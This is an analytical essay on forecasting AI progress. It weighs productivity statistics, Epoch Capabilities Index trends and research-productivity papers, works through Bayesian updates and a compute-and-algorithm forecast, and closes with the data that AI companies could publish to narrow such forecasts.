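AI's effect on US productivity appeared small as of mid-2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), attributes the recent rise in productivity growth mostly to factors that predate generative AI. It also reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, while the models are improving steadily and, by some measures, at an accelerating rate.

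The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. He estimates that US productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the past decade, and thinks firms are starting to benefit from earlier investments in AI. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* says that the data are noisy and that spending on AI infrastructure may have caused much of the GDP growth. It also notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

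Those two growth rates differ by 1.3 percentage points, and economists disagree about whether AI caused any of the difference. Aghion and Bunel forecast a gain of about 0.7 points a year from AI, and Acemoglu forecasts 0.07. A single year of national statistics can't show which forecast is right, let alone measure the effect of one new model. GDP can also overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it counts the construction of data centres, and understate AI's wider benefits, according to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026).

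Better statistics wouldn't fully solve the problem. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that GDP growth is a poor guide for comparing possible technological futures. If people could choose between two random futures 20 years from now, he thinks they should often prefer the one in which GDP grew more slowly.

Weak productivity growth is good evidence against a claim that AI already adds several percentage points a year to economic growth. If it persisted until 2030, it would also rule out the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, though it wouldn't show whether the models had fallen short or firms had been slow to use them. Weak growth can't show that AI capabilities have stopped rising, because while most firms hardly use AI, productivity would be much the same whether the best models had improved greatly over the past year or not at all. Strong productivity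 growth wouldn't show that capabilities are still rising either, because firms might just be learning to use older models.

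## How to weigh the papers against the trend data

Trend data show how fast AI has improved while compute, staff and budgets were all growing quickly. The papers on research productivity help estimate what would happen if one of those inputs grew more slowly. A forecaster can combine them by starting from the trend and adjusting it only for inputs whose growth is likely to speed up or slow down.

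### Choosing the quantity, the date and the baseline

A forecast needs a quantity, a date and some way to settle whether it came true. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028, as Cunningham and colleagues report. His forecast has a date, but people could disagree about how much human help a system can get and still count as autonomous. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a more precise forecast, that AI systems will be able to do month-long software tasks at the end of 2027 if the recent trend continues and at the end of 2029 at the slower long-run rate. But METR would need much longer tasks than it has now to check either date.

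The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is easier to use. A forecaster could ask how many points higher the best public model will score in September 2028 than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026. The forecaster should specify the version of the index, because Epoch AI may change the scale as it adds models and tests, and should also specify how to treat deliberate pauses.

The baseline depends on where the trend starts. Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year covers the period since the first reasoning models, in September 2024. Models without reasoning have gained 6 points a year. The average from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra is just under 12. Someone who thinks reasoning brought only a temporary boost could use a lower baseline, but should then say when the boost will end.

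The estimated rate also depends on which benchmarks are included. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped some benchmarks at random, 95 percent of their estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year on their original scale, or roughly 10 to 15 ECI points a year.

Extrapolating ECI scores has worked reasonably well over short periods. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated a trend of about 13 ECI points a year. Extending that trend from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives about 164 for September 2026, or 162 to 167 given the uncertainty in the slope. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, at the top of that range. An extrapolation from September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year, because reasoning models were just arriving. Neither test shows how well extrapolation works when compute growth changes.

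### What the papers can add

Whether an input will leave its trend is a separate question from what would happen if it did. Budgets, chip orders and power supplies are evidence on the former, while the papers on research productivity mostly concern the latter. The two questions combine as follows:

chance of a slowdown = (chance that inputs slow × chance of a slowdown if they do) + (chance that inputs hold × chance of a slowdown if they do)

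Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that inputs will grow more slowly. If they do, she puts the chance of slower AI progress at 60 percent, and if they don't, at 10 percent. Her overall chance of a slowdown is 35 percent. She then reads the study by Bloom and his co-authors, decides that research does need growing effort, and raises the 60 percent to 90. Her overall chance rises to 50 percent. A forecaster who had already put that conditional chance at 90 percent would have no reason to change her forecast.

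News about inputs instead changes the estimate of how fast those inputs will grow. For example, Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and of $85 billion worth of projects over three years. This is fairly weak evidence that compute growth will slow, since four companies alone plan to invest over $700 billion in 2026.

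The papers also give no reason to forecast slower progress than the trend simply because ideas are getting harder to find. If this is happening, it was already happening during the years the trend covers, so lowering the forecast for it would count the same difficulty twice.

### Falling research productivity and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a forecast:

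odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if a slowdown is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if none is coming. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of one and does not change the odds of a slowdown.

Falling research productivity is weak evidence that a slowdown is coming. In computer chips, it fell for decades without progress slowing, so anyone who relied on it would have had the same reason to predict a slowdown in 1975, 1990 and 2005.

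Research productivity has to fall whenever effort rises and growth is steady, so a fall would be informative only if it more than offset the rise in effort. If productivity fell to a fifth while effort tripled, the technology's growth rate would have dropped by 40 percent, but anyone could see that slowdown directly in the growth rate.

The table compares this with other observations, for someone who initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a slowdown in the next two years. The probabilities are invented to show the method.

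| Observation | Chance if a slowdown is coming | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research productivity keeps falling | 99% | 99% | 1 | 20% |
| Leading developers cut their orders for compute | 50% | 10% | 5 | 56% |
| New models from several developers fall well below the trend | 40% | 4% | 10 | 71% |
| Developers' compute grows at the old rate for another year | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 11% |

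People will disagree about these probabilities, but they can at least argue about the difference between the two columns. Multiplying the ratios together can overstate the evidence. If developers cut their orders and their next models then disappoint, the disappointing models may be partly a result of the cuts, so they add less evidence than their own ratio suggests.

### A worked forecast

The forecast below is original arithmetic based on published estimates, not a published forecast. It uses three inputs:

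- The ECI rises 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. This is the value that Cunningham and colleagues use.
- Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the four- to fivefold range that they cite for the period since 2010.
- Algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year.

The yearly gain is then

6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3) = 6.5 × (1.50 + 1.10) ≈ 17 points

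The observed gain is 14 to 16 points, which the model slightly overestimates. Now suppose compute growth halves in logarithmic terms, from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year. The last column starts from GPT-6 Astra's 167 and assumes the change happens at once.

| Case | Growth of compute | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | ECI points a year | Best score in September 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs stay on trend | 4.5x | 3x | 17 | 201 |
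| Compute slows, algorithms don't | 2.1x | 3x | 12 | 191 |
| Compute slows, and algorithms slow in proportion | 2.1x | 1.7x | 8.5 | 184 |

A forecaster who trusts the observed trend more than the formula can scale the results so that the top row gives 15 points. The other two rows then give about 10.7 and 7.5.

The middle row holds only if researchers keep finding improvements at the old rate with fewer extra chips for experiments. The bottom row applies if experimental compute is the only limit on research, or if better methods help only as training runs get larger. Actual progress will probably fall between these two rows, and nearer the middle row at first, because algorithmic progress takes time to adjust. Progress could be faster than in the middle row if AI systems took over much more of the research.

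Even the bottom row, a gain of 8.5 points a year, is far from a plateau. That is about the pace of 2023 and early 2024, when few people said AI was moving slowly.

### Where the 6.5 comes from

Cunningham and colleagues obtained the 6.5 by fitting a line to ECI scores and the logarithm of training compute across many models. But the models trained with more compute were usually also newer and used better algorithms. Some of the gain from better algorithms is therefore counted as a gain from compute, which makes the slope too steep.

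Ho and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, where the developer had used the same methods and data. For three generations of Meta's Llama models, the average slope was 0.168 on their original scale. Pooling all models with known compute gave 0.22, but they warn that this method is biased upwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 differ by 0.84 on that scale and by 20 points on the public ECI, so the two slopes are roughly equivalent to 4 and 5.2 ECI points, both below 6.5.

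Newer scores from Epoch AI support the same conclusion. Llama 3.1 scores 115.4 with 8 billion parameters and 129 with 405 billion. Meta trained both versions on the same text, so the larger one used about 50 times as much compute. The score rises by only 3.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute.

The estimates from single families also have problems. They range from about 2.9 to 4.8 points across the three Llama generations, and none of those models had the reasoning training behind many recent gains. Compute figures are also scarce for recent models from the leading companies, according to a comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so even the pooled slope depends heavily on older and openly released models. Random errors in the compute figures would make a fitted slope too shallow, and so would including small models that learned from a larger model's outputs,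 because they score well for the compute used in their own training. The true value could be above or below 6.5, but the comparisons within families make a lower value more likely.

A lower slope changes the forecast less than one might expect. The next table shows how fast algorithms must have improved if total progress is held at 15 points a year and compute growth at 4.5-fold. It then halves compute growth, as before.

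| ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase | Implied growth of algorithmic efficiency | Points a year if only compute slows | Points a year if both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 2.2x | 10.1 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 4.5x | 11.2 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 9.4x | 12.0 | 7.5 |

If the slope is lower, a compute slowdown has a smaller direct effect on progress, but the forecast depends more on whether algorithms can keep improving without fast compute growth. That uncertainty therefore matters more than an error in the 6.5, and it can't be resolved from the index.

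### How soon the scores could show a slowdown

Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for recent leading models extend about three points either way, so the standard error of the difference between two such models' scores is close to three points if their errors are independent. The table uses that figure to compare steady progress of 15 points a year with a slowdown to 7.5, again starting from a 20 percent chance of the slowdown.

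| Gain observed over one year | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the slowdown afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 6.5 | 62% |
| 11 points | 1.2 | 24% |
| 15 points | 0.04 | 1% |

So one year of scores could be strong evidence or almost none. A milder slowdown, from 15 points to 12, would take longer to detect, because the difference would be about one standard error after one year and two standard errors after two years.

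Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their method would detect a sudden doubling of the pace of progress. With moderate noise, it took two to three months if all models sped up. But the method reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that contained none. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, a reported acceleration would have a likelihood ratio of only 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.38), enough to raise a 20 percent probability of an acceleration to about 40 percent. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for further study. They didn't test it on slowdowns, but a forecaster looking for one in a few months of scores faces the same kind of noise.

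### The forecasters' records

A group's forecasts deserve more weight if its past forecasts were accurate, but the most relevant predictions are mostly too recent to score. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records on other questions. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8 percent.

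Tripling the growth rate is a very demanding standard. In the worked forecast, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. If its logarithmic growth rate tripled, it would grow about 2,500-fold a year, and the ECI would rise by around 50 points a year. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is well short of triple.

The outcome will be only weak evidence about which group to trust. The likelihood ratio will be 2.5 in the experts' favour (20% to 8%) if the tripling happens, and only 1.15 in the superforecasters' favour (92% to 80%) if it doesn't. Judging the two groups properly would take many such questions, preferably with dates much sooner than 2029.

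The Forecasting Research Institute's larger survey on economic growth has the same problem. Its questions are about 2030 and 2050, so it shows what people expect and where they disagree, but we can't yet tell who is right.

The AI Futures Project has graded its own earlier predictions, which most forecasters don't do, but the grades depend on which measures it used. Naam's comparison with tasks inside OpenAI and Google makes the time horizons in *AI 2027* look more than 100 times too long, while a comparison on METR's tidier tasks would show a much smaller error. The fairest grade uses the measure that the forecast originally named. It should also compare the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace, because a scenario can miss a date by having the wrong starting point or the wrong rate, and only a wrong rate makes the error grow every year.

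Shifts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, are even easier to misread. If the median date for general AI moves forward by two years, that reflects a change in opinion among users, but it doesn't show whether the old date or the new one was better. A long series of shifts in the same direction would suggest that forecasters were missing some of the available evidence, because if they used all of it, they shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next. Such a series could also occur because different people joined the question.

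These records don't justify giving any one group much more weight than the trend. Short extrapolations have been tested a few times, while long-range forecasts of automated research or general AI have hardly been tested. Cunningham and colleagues suggest finding better ways to reward people for joining prediction markets on AI, which could produce forecasts that are easier to score.

### The data that would help most

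Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could collect and, in their view, feasibly publish. These would do most to narrow the forecast:

- The training compute of each model released since 2024.
- The share of research spending that goes to researchers, experimental compute and the running of AI systems that do research, with the growth of each. Published headcounts don't separate researchers from other employees.
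- Total research spending, together with a price index made for AI research.
- Algorithmic efficiency at several scales of compute, which would show how much of it depends on larger training runs.
- Randomised trials of how much a more capable model adds to research.

Training compute should be the easiest figure to publish, since it takes only one number per model, and the worked forecast depends on how fast it grows. If the ECI gains 15 points a year and each 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds 6.5 points, the effect of a slowdown depends on the current growth rate. Halving that rate would reduce the yearly gain by 3.6 points if compute now triples every year (it would then triple every two years), or by 5.8 points if it now grows sixfold a year.

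The trials would address the largest unknown in the case for self-sustaining acceleration. A company could randomly assign teams to use its newest model or an older one, then compare what they achieve. If the models were one ECI point apart, the trial would have to distinguish the 15 percent gain needed to reach the threshold from the 9 percent gain estimated so far, which would be difficult. If they were five points apart, those gains would be about 100 percent and 50 percent, and a trial of reasonable size might be able to detect the difference. But it would have to measure research results, not just how quickly people finish their own tasks.

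Companies could also spend the same amount on AI agents, people and mixed teams, and compare their results on real problems from the companies' own training work. Existing test results are hard to reduce to one number. Cunningham and colleagues note that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, yet often fail at complex debugging. If a company published results on both kinds of work for each new model, outsiders could see whether AI's contribution to research is growing faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.
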